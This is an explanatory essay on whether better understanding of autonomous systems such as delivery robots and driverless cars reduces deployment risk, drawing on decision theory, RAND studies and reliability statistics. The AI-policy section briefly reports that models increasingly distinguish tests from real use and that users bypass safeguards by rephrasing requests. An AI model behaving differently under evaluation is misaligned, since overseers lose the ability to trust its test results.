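# Does a better understanding of autonomous systems make them less risky to deploy?

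## What autonomy, understanding and risk mean here

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in conditions its designers could not fully list in advance. Driverless taxis are the familiar example, and others survey the seabed, trade shares at high frequency or carry groceries along a pavement. Deploying such a system means using it in the real world, where it can harm people who had no part in building it. "Understanding" a system can mean several different things. Engineers who find a fault can fix it, which may make deployment less risky, but some kinds of understanding have no effect on the risk.

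### Automated and autonomous machines

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous system as one that people give a goal and that chooses how to achieve it. For example, somebody gives a delivery vehicle a destination on a public street, and its software has to work out from sensor signals whether a van ahead is parked or about to pull out, and then choose a response. A welding arm in a car plant may also run all day without human control, but it works inside a fenced cell where parts arrive in the same place at the same angle, and it stops if somebody opens the gate. Leahy and colleagues call such a robot automated rather than autonomous, because its owners control the surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do.

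So independence from human control does not by itself distinguish autonomy from automation, and neither does intelligence. Even quite a simple machine counts as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex enough environment. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) applied a similar test and judged that most of the systems then in cars, homes and factories were automated rather than autonomous.

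Some definitions of autonomy are broader or narrower than this one. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) requires only that a system make its own decisions or take its own actions without human supervision, a definition that arguably includes the welding arm. A British military doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons able to understand higher-level intent. Watts objected in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, that this standard was very high and possibly unattainable.

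The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of risk. To predict what the welding arm will do, an engineer needs to know the arm and the cell it works in, but predicting what the delivery vehicle will do also requires knowing the street.

### Operating domain, and two ways of not knowing

Makers of autonomous systems cope with the variety of real-world conditions partly by limiting which ones they promise to handle. A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, tasks, users) in which it is meant to work. The maker does not vouch for the system outside that domain. When Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides in 2020, it did so only within limited areas.

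Leahy and colleagues point out that such a boundary can fail in two ways. A vehicle may leave the conditions its makers intended, or the makers may have described those conditions badly, so that the vehicle gets into trouble while still inside its stated domain. The second mistake is like a tent label that gives the wrong wind limit, which the camper can't notice until the wind picks up.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. For example, a house buyer who doesn't know whether the roof leaks can have a surveyor check. This is usually contrasted with uncertainty that seems to lie in the thing itself, such as the roll of a die. The distinction isn't entirely firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the same uncertainty can count as chance in one model and as missing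 knowledge in another.

Ignorance is the deeper problem of not knowing which outcomes are possible. A buyer who has never heard of disused mine workings assigns them no probability at all and doesn't ask the surveyor to look for them. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) illustrates the distinction with a roulette table and a jungle. A gambler at the table can calculate every probability. An explorer entering the jungle knows about the tigers but can only guess at the odds of an attack, and the jungle probably also holds dangerous species the explorer has never heard of. Hansson argued that decisions about new technologies are more like entering the jungle.

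Evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right sort of evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an invented example. Suppose the outcome in condition A is always a fair coin flip, while the outcome in condition B depends entirely on a hidden fact with two equally likely values. Someone who collects data only in condition A will remain exactly one bit uncertain about B, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, no matter how many observations they make. A single observation in condition B removes all of that uncertainty.

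Real data usually mixes conditions, so the amount needed to include the informative cases depends on how rare they are. If a delivery robot meets a wet kerb on average once in every 10,000 crossings, there is about a 61% chance that 5,000 crossings will include none. Young also shows that disagreement among several separately trained networks, a popular gauge of uncertainty, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. The proof concerns idealised training, so it does not establish how often this happens in practice, but it does show that agreement among the networks is not proof that nothing remains to learn.

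### Risk

Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), multiplying the two became standard after an American study of reactor safety in 1975. *Risk* gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, so the expected toll is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. An expected toll omits some things people care about. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1-in-10 chance of killing ten both come to one expected death, but a person may have good moral reasons for treating one as worse than the other.

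Risk in this sense depends on the facts, whereas uncertainty depends on what somebody knows about them. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. It isn't, so there was never any risk of poisoning, and looking the snake up would only remove the walker's uncertainty.

### Understanding, and four things that go by the name

*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) applies the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding to safety engineering. Elgin distinguishes understanding from a store of facts and describes it as "an epistemic commitment to a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information". The information has to be based on fact and respond to evidence, and it has to let its holder draw inferences and perhaps act. Bloomfield mainly takes from this the idea of grasp, which means that a person who understands a system can use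 an account of it to reason, explain and act, rather than only recite it. A technician may lack this grasp despite having memorised every entry in a robot's fault log, and have no idea what would happen if somebody mounted the camera five centimetres higher.

The account need not be true in every detail. Engineers use simplifications, and Elgin calls the helpful ones "felicitous falsehoods". For example, a stopping-distance formula that treats all dry asphalt as alike is false but works well for designing brakes. Besides being coherent, the account must be tied to the world by samples (test results, prototypes, incidents). Each sample must have the feature it stands for, so tests on dry kerbs, however many, cannot serve as samples of wet ones.

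Some philosophers dispute parts of this. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a theory that ties understanding strictly to truth. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, doubts that understanding requires commitment, and describes a creationist professor who teaches evolution superbly while believing it false. Gordon's objection seems right for engineering, where an inspector can understand a manufacturer's safety argument very well and reject it. The dispute over truth matters less to a decision about deployment, which depends on whether somebody understands the machine well enough to predict, explain and correct its behaviour. How good that understanding must be varies with the decision, since a formula that works on dry streets may fail when it rains.

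A claim to understand an autonomous system can leave unclear who understands it and what they understand. For example, a robot the size of a picnic box might carry groceries along pavements and misjudge wet kerbs. A film of water reflects the sky, so the software places the kerb's edge a few centimetres from where it is, and occasionally a wheel goes over and the robot tips into the road. A company that claims to understand this robot could mean any of four things.

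A record of past behaviour, such as how many crossings the grocery robot has made and how often it has fallen, is the best source of probabilities where it exists. Hansson gives the example of airbags, whose failure rate engineers can get from accident statistics. But a new car model has no statistics, and figures from its predecessor mislead if the design has changed much. Similarly, the grocery robot's logs from a dry summer would look excellent but wouldn't show how often it falls in wet weather.

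The company could instead have a proof that the robot behaves as specified, for instance that it always stops when its software registers an edge within 20 centimetres. That can be true in all weathers and still not help at a kerb if the software has put the edge in the wrong place. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers often have to prove things about a model of the system because the system itself is too complicated. A proof about a model that leaves out rain does not establish how the robot will behave in rain.

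Another kind of understanding is knowing the internal mechanism that produces a system's behaviour. An engineer who has traced the falls to reflections can predict trouble on polished stone, even though the logs contain no examples of it. This kind of understanding is often hard to get for software that has learned its behaviour from examples.

Last, understanding can mean what the person supervising the system believes about it. Even if the engineers know a lot about reflections, a remote operator who believes that the robots slow down for every kerb will not press the stop button unless someone passes that knowledge on.

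### What knowledge does to risk

Suppose now that the company learns about the wet kerbs. What happens to the risk depends on which of three things the knowledge changes.

Better understanding may change the hazard itself. If the engineers add a sensor that reflections do not affect, the robot is less likely to fall at each wet kerb. Car airbags improved in this way. Before airbags were introduced on a mass scale around 1990, their designers had tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many builds, but airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk, engineers then studied the real accidents and substantially reduced both the number and the severity of the injuries.

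Knowledge of a fault may change how often the robots encounter the conditions that trigger it. Without fixing the fault, the company can keep the robots indoors when it rains so that they encounter fewer wet kerbs.

Better understanding may instead change only the estimate of risk. If the company learns that a robot falls at one wet kerb in 1,000, not one in 10,000 as it had believed, its forecast of falls rises tenfold, but the danger on the pavement stays the same.

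The expected number of falls is the number of wet kerbs crossed times the chance of a fall at each.

| What the company does | Wet kerbs crossed in a year | Chance of a fall at each | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Repairs the fault | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| Keeps robots in when it rains | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Corrects its estimate and stops there | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
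| Repairs the fault, then expands fiftyfold | 5,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 100 |

A corrected estimate is still useful, because without it the company would have had no reason to repair anything. But it reduces harm only through what people do in response. Leahy and colleagues make a similar point about a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the change, but detecting it does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

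The last row is the awkward one. The repair was real, each crossing is fifty times safer, and the road sees as many falls as before. (It also sees fifty times as many wet-weather crossings, which the company would fairly point out.)

### Two opening positions

Many engineers start from the view that autonomous systems are dangerous mostly because people don't understand them well enough, and that study reduces the danger. Leahy and colleagues come close to this view. They trace much of the difficulty to limited knowledge, including "unknown unknowns" that nobody anticipated at the design stage, and they want people to be able to verify these systems before they reach daily life. Bloomfield cites a joint report by American agencies which found that, for decades, investment in producing software had exceeded investment in understanding it. If too little understanding is the problem, more study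 is the solution, and the airbags are a case where it worked. But Leahy and colleagues concede that designers cannot model an aspect of the environment that they do not know about. Study may therefore go on for a long time without addressing the danger that matters.

The opposing view is that studying autonomous systems increases people's confidence in them, and their use, faster than it reduces the danger. Hansson describes a "tuxedo syndrome", in which people treat the uncertainties of a jungle as if they were the known odds of a casino. Analysts quantify the dangers they can identify, and they and their clients then wrongly believe they know the risks. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) retells an old philosophers' story about a turkey that grows more confident of being fed with each morning's feed and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday.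 According to the encyclopedia, engineers learned from the *Titanic* that better early barriers help little if they lead people to neglect later ones, in that case the lifeboats. Bloomfield writes that people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, and that tools that write fluent safety documents may reinforce that belief with what he calls "persuasive paperwork".

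None of these writers concludes that people should study machines less. Hansson thinks that tracing chains of possible failures is a good way to find weak points, and Bloomfield wants decision-makers to record what they actually understand. Their examples show that false confidence is possible. The opposing view depends on the stronger claim that confidence and use usually grow faster than faults disappear, and a handful of examples cannot establish a rate. The optimists also need evidence about rates, since total harm falls only if the harm per use drops by a larger factor than use grows. The two sides could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about how companies, regulators and operators respond to engineers' findings, and those responses may well differ between a taxi fleet and a hospital robot.

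## When information improves the decision to deploy

A company that learns more about its robots can repair them or keep them indoors, but it must first decide whether to deploy them at all. Suppose a new robot has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous and is otherwise sound. Deploying a dangerous robot causes a loss of 100, and deploying a sound one brings a gain of 10, in any units that put injuries and benefits on one scale. Deploying the robot without learning more has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 8 − 20 = −12. Keeping it in the laboratory is worth 0, so the company should keep it there, even though the robot is probably sound.

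### What a test is worth

Now suppose the company can run a test that passes every sound robot and catches 90% of dangerous ones, and it deploys only after a pass. The expected gain is still 8, because a sound robot always passes. The probability that a robot is dangerous and still passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which makes the expected loss 2. The plan is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the company would gain by paying any price below 6 for the test. This 6 is the test's value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they get certain evidence first.

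In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a single rational decision maker's choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle about a racehorse. A gambler can work out the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact plus everything else known about the race. Both calculations may be correct, so it isn't obvious why the gambler should prefer the one that uses more evidence. Good answered that bets based on more evidence have an expected payoff at least as high as bets based on less. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

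The proof depends on a simple fact about sums. Someone who looks at the evidence first can choose the best act for each possible result, while someone who doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. If f(j, k) is what act j contributes to expected value in the cases where result k comes up, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

With the 90% test, deploying contributes 6 in the cases where the robot passes and −18 in the cases where it fails. Staying in the laboratory contributes 0 in both. A company that sees the result before deciding can deploy the robot if it passes and keep it in the laboratory if it fails, for a total of 6. Without the result, the company has to choose between deploying in both cases, for a total of 6 − 18 = −12, and staying in the laboratory, for a total of 0.

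The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, so the evidence has no value for that decision. This happens if the test catches only 50% of dangerous robots. Deploying after a pass is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot should stay in the laboratory whether it passes or fails. A pass should change the decision only if the test catches more than 60% of dangerous robots. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice behind Good's theorem is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. By that standard, even good trials are no use to the launch decision if the manufacturer will launch on 1 March whatever the results.

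### When the theorem applies

Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and real deployments violate most of them at some point. The evidence has to be free, and Ahmed and Salow point out that this means losing no time or opportunities, as well as spending no money. The options also have to stay available while the decision maker gathers evidence. If a hospital's offer to buy the robot lapses during a six-month trial, the company ends the trial with worse options than it had at the start.

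The theorem assumes that gathering information doesn't change the facts that determine how well each act turns out. Inspecting a robot's code meets this condition, but a trial on a public pavement may not, because the trial itself can hurt somebody. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where a rival changes plans after learning what the company knows.

The decision maker must update correctly and then act on the updated beliefs, which matters a great deal when the test is weak. After a robot passes the 50% test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9), but with these gains and losses deployment is worthwhile only below about 9%. The test is therefore worthless to a manager who updates correctly, and harmful to one who treats a pass as clearance, with an expected value of −2. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that the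 theorem fails when people take a signal at face value, forget things or think wishfully.

Good's decision maker also begins with a complete list of hypotheses and a definite probability for each. Hansson's explorer in the jungle has no such list, and a test designed around the dangers on the list may miss the others. Definite probabilities are hard to come by too. An engineering team might honestly say only that the chance of danger lies between 5% and 40%. At 5%, deploying blind is worth 4.5, and at 40% it is worth −34. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by philosophers who study such ranges, shows that Good's result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. (*Can free evidence be bad?* calls this a puzzle, because paying to avoid free evidence still looks irrational.)

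Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock to argue that even a careful reasoner with definite probabilities may do worse with more information. The clock's single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either side. Somebody offers two bets, one that the hand is on an odd number and one that it is on an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses. The person buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, and could have predicted this before looking.

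The example relies on a disputed account of what someone learns from a glance, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. The failures that matter for deployment are probably more ordinary, such as a deadline that leaves little time to gather evidence or a manager who misinterprets a passing test result.

### Better decisions and more harm

The 90% test improved the company's decision but raised expected harm from 0 to 2. Without the test, the company would have kept the robot in the laboratory, where it could hurt nobody. The information from the test made the robot worth deploying, even though deployment carried some risk.

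Whether a test raises or lowers harm depends on what the company would have done without it. If the chance of danger had been 5% from the start, the company would have deployed the robot even without a test, so the same test would have cut expected harm from 5 to 0.5.

| Chance of danger | What the company does | Expected gain | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Keeps the robot in the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
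| 20% | Deploys blind | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| 20% | Deploys after a pass on the 90% test | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | Deploys after a pass on the 50% test | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 5% | Deploys blind | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | Deploys after a pass on the 90% test | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

To judge whether a safety test made the public safer, we have to know whether the machine would have been deployed without it. A product with a launch date and a queue of buyers often would have been. If regulators or insurers would otherwise have blocked the machine, the test may be the reason it is deployed. Deploying it can still be the right choice, since the gain of 8 also goes to somebody, perhaps to patients who get their medicines sooner.

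These sums also hold only if the decision maker counts all of the harm. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of it would value launching without a test at 8 − 2 = 6 and go ahead, even at a 20% chance of danger. The 90% test is worth only 1.8 to that company, so under Good's theorem it has no reason to spend more than that on testing, although the test would spare the public 18 units of expected harm.

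### Waiting before an irreversible step

So far the company has been able to get its evidence before launch, but some evidence comes only from use. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is in wide use and hard to change. For example, a city with ten delivery robots could redesign its rules for them in an afternoon. The same change would be expensive once shops have closed their loading bays and pharmacies have let their drivers go.

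One response is to wait. Economists have worked out that waiting has value when an action is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more about them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wilderness that could be developed but never restored. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

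Deploying a system now can be a mistake even when its expected value is positive. Deploying the robot with a 5% chance of danger today is worth 4.5, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would favor it. But if the 90% test will be ready in a year, waiting for it is worth 9 minus the value lost to the delay, so the company should wait unless that loss is more than 4.5.

If the launch is reversible, and the company can recall a dangerous robot quickly enough to limit the damage to 10 units instead of 100, deploying today is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. That is as much as waiting for the test, without the year's delay.

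The opportunity to learn while waiting matters as much as irreversibility. Naturalists can study a valley without flooding it, but a company that keeps its robots in a warehouse may learn almost nothing about how they handle wet kerbs. If the useful evidence comes only from use, a long delay has drawbacks and doesn't provide that evidence. This case suits Collingridge's remedy of trial and error in small steps, with designs that people can still alter and mistakes they can tolerate. A city might license ten robots before a thousand, but this would be an experiment on its residents and would raise the ethical questions that any such experiment does.

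### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

Delaying deployment harms people when the new machine would have replaced something more dangerous. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) described a way to estimate how many deaths driverless cars would prevent or cause under different assumptions. Kalra and Groves, who worked at the American research institute RAND, used the model that year in a study called *The Enemy of Good*. It compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

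RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 possible futures for driverless cars. In the early launch, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than a human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles travelled. In the late launch, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40. By 2070, the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late launch 580,000.

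Early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them. This is partly because a small fleet has little effect on total deaths, so over fifty years the safety of the first cars matters much less than how quickly the cars improve and spread. Human drivers were responsible for more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that drove 1% of all miles would save about 37 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and cause about 37 more deaths if they were 10% more dangerous. Cars that drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer would save more than 26,000 lives a year.

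But the model's user chooses how fast the cars improve and spread, and Kalra and Groves say explicitly that the model does not predict either rate. The early launch, set in 2020, is also hypothetical, since nobody could buy such a car then. The result is best read as a conditional claim. If the cars are a little safer at the start, and if putting them on the road helps them improve and spread, then waiting until they are nearly perfect leads to more deaths than deploying them early.

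The first "if" is difficult to check because, as RAND notes, there was no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver, let alone nearly perfect. The model assumes an answer to the question the company with the robot was trying to settle by testing. The second "if" is less likely to hold for a company that learns mostly from simulation or doesn't study its crashes.

Public reaction could also change the results. Kalra thought that a backlash after a crash might halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so the right time to deploy is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.) None of this justifies waiting until the cars are nearly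 perfect. Defenders of that policy would have to show that early cars are less safe than they appear, or that waiting would provide information that putting the cars on the road wouldn't.

### What precaution adds

Many people's first instinct about an unpredictable machine is precaution, but versions of the precautionary principle give quite different advice. Under a strict version, nobody may introduce a technology until its developers prove that it will harm no one. The robot that passed the 90% test fails this standard because it still has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. A car 90% safer than a human driver would fail too. Banning both would give up a net value of 6 from the robot and the thousands of lives a year that the car would save. The strict version also prevents developers from gathering evidence that comes only from use, so they could never complete the required proof.

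The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, contains a milder version of the precautionary principle. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This fits well with Arrow and Fisher's argument. Irreversibility is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, since anyone who demands proof of harm first may get it too late to use it.

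The milder version is harder to apply to cars, because people will die whether driverless cars are launched or delayed. Deaths caused by human drivers are serious and irreversible, so a supporter of early launch could cite the Rio wording too. The word "cost-effective" doesn't settle the matter, because judging what is cost-effective requires the same estimates of danger, benefit and delay that the principle was supposed to let people act without. The principle does rule out the argument that uncertainty by itself is a reason to carry on as before, which is useful when the harm could be very large and permanent.

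### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments now face a similar problem with general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or operating a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The systems' abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Badly chosen rules can therefore become hard to change, as well as the technologies that Collingridge mainly worried about.

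Several findings in the same review make the dilemma worse than it was for the robot. Performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how risky a system will be in use, and AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A regulator may therefore not know whether a test catches 90% of dangerous systems or 50%, and the right decision at 90% is the opposite of the right decision at 50%. Developers also release some models as "open-weight", which means anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. The case for waiting is stronger for these models than for those a developer can withdraw.

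Developers can sometimes choose an option between withholding a model and releasing it without restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Whether that was wise depends on how well the safeguards work, and some users could still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

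*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for AI with very broad abilities, rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms because by the time anyone observes them, it is too late. But it accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore tackles some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would make them possible. According to the plan, researchers should still foresee the deferred risks in time, provided safety research accelerates along with the technology. That condition matters because postponing a safeguard for a system already in use, unlike postponing a launch, leaves the public exposed while researchers learn.

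The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. The first requires specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the second requires developers to show evidence of safety before release. They can lead to opposite outcomes when there is no evidence. If the robot is untested and has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the first allows its release, at an expected value of −12, while the second keeps it in the laboratory, at 0. If the chance is 5%, release has an expected value of 4.5, which is lost under the second.

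## What testing and operation can show about failure rates

A rule that requires evidence of safety before release works only if developers can produce that evidence. For a driverless car, the most natural evidence is a long drive in traffic without a serious accident, and a short calculation gives the length required.

### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal accident on every mile, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal accident is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. A car whose rate is r or worse therefore has at most a 5% chance of driving 3/r miles without a fatal accident. If a car does drive that far without one, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below r. By the same rule, to show that its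 delivery robot falls at fewer than one wet kerb in 10,000, a company has to watch it cross about 30,000 without a fall.

The 95% measures how reliably the test catches bad cars. The probability that a particular car is good also depends on what people had reason to believe about the car before the drive.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

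A death during the drive makes the test longer. If m is the number of deaths expected over the whole drive at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), and the chance of seeing at most two is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). Setting each to 5% gives the distances below.

| Deaths during the drive | Deaths expected at the human rate (m) | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
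| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Tests over these distances can only show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are safer takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars are 20% safer, developers need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If the cars are 5% safer, developers need 215 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

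Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times more common than deaths. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles of driving. Developers can therefore measure their cars' injury rate long before their fatality rate, though both take longer to measure as the cars get safer.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher based in Britain, defended RAND's conclusion on those terms in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that the wait will be long if accident-free distance is the only evidence.

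### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter standard. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that critical equipment in civil airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single type of critical system, and each aircraft carries many. Under the 3/r rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

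Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a slightly stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

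Faster testing can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. If it takes one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time falls to about 16 months. But a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

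Littlewood and Strigini also asked in 1993 what anyone can conclude from a stretch of failure-free running. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. The program has run for t hours without failing, and the engineer wants the chance that it will run for another t. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

∫e^(−2λt) dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) ÷ (1/t) = 1/2.

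A program that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of a thousand more is only 50%. For a 90% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, the program must already have run for 90 hours without failure. To reduce the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, it needs ten billion hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

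### What prior knowledge is worth

Developers normally know something about a car's failure rate before it goes on the road. For example, the car may have a separate, fairly simple safety system whose only job is to stop it, and engineers may have checked that system by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can combine such a prior belief with the results of a test drive. But a standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. Developers therefore have to make up some of the probabilities, and these can determine the result when the drive produces few failures or none.

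Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) extend conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The engineers state only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90% confident the cars' death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. Many detailed sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a drive without deaths, that set assigns the remaining 10% to the cars being only just deadlier than human drivers, because those are the unsafe cars most likely to complete the drive without a death.

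The engineers' odds that the cars meet the human standard then start at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. After n clean miles they have risen to 9 × e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19, so

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's distance. If the engineers are only 10% confident at first, their starting odds are 1/9 and they need 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure.

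The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior belief, which may be wrong. A fleet as deadly as human drivers has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, but only a 5% chance of covering 275 million. Suppose the engineers claimed 90% confidence when their evidence justified only 10%. After 69 million miles without a death, they would report 95% confidence, but the same formula starting from 10% gives 19%. The method avoids adding invented detail to the prior belief, but it doesn't check whether the evidence justified 90%.

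One death also adds more to the distance such engineers need than it does for an assessor who started with no beliefs. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, and their assumption that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, it raises the distance needed to show parity with human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable reading of the engineers' belief is now that the good cars are almost perfect, and a death is very unlikely with almost perfect cars.

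Knowledge from design and inspection can replace much of the driving, provided someone knows how often such knowledge has been right before. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the fraction of similar systems that, after similar checks, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that few people collect such figures.

### Testing that removes faults

So far, the driving has only measured how dangerous the cars are without making them safer, just as correcting the estimate for the robots at wet kerbs did not change their risk. If each fault that a test exposes is repaired, the same hours of testing also make the system safer, and engineers can put an upper limit on the remaining danger.

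Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a simple version of this limit. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and engineers remove each one for good the first time it causes a failure. A fault that strikes at rate λ has a chance e^(−λt) of staying hidden for t hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is λe^(−λt). The derivative, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), is zero when λ = 1/t, and the contribution there is 1/(et). No fault can contribute more than that on average, whatever its rate. With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

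N/(et).

For 100 faults and a million hours of use, the limit is 100 ÷ 2,718,000, or about 0.000037 failures per hour, which is one failure in roughly 27,000 hours. Engineers find and remove frequent faults early, while very rare faults remain but seldom cause failures. The faults that add most to the expected failure rate are those that cause a failure about once in a million hours, because they are common enough to matter and still have a 37% chance of having gone undetected.

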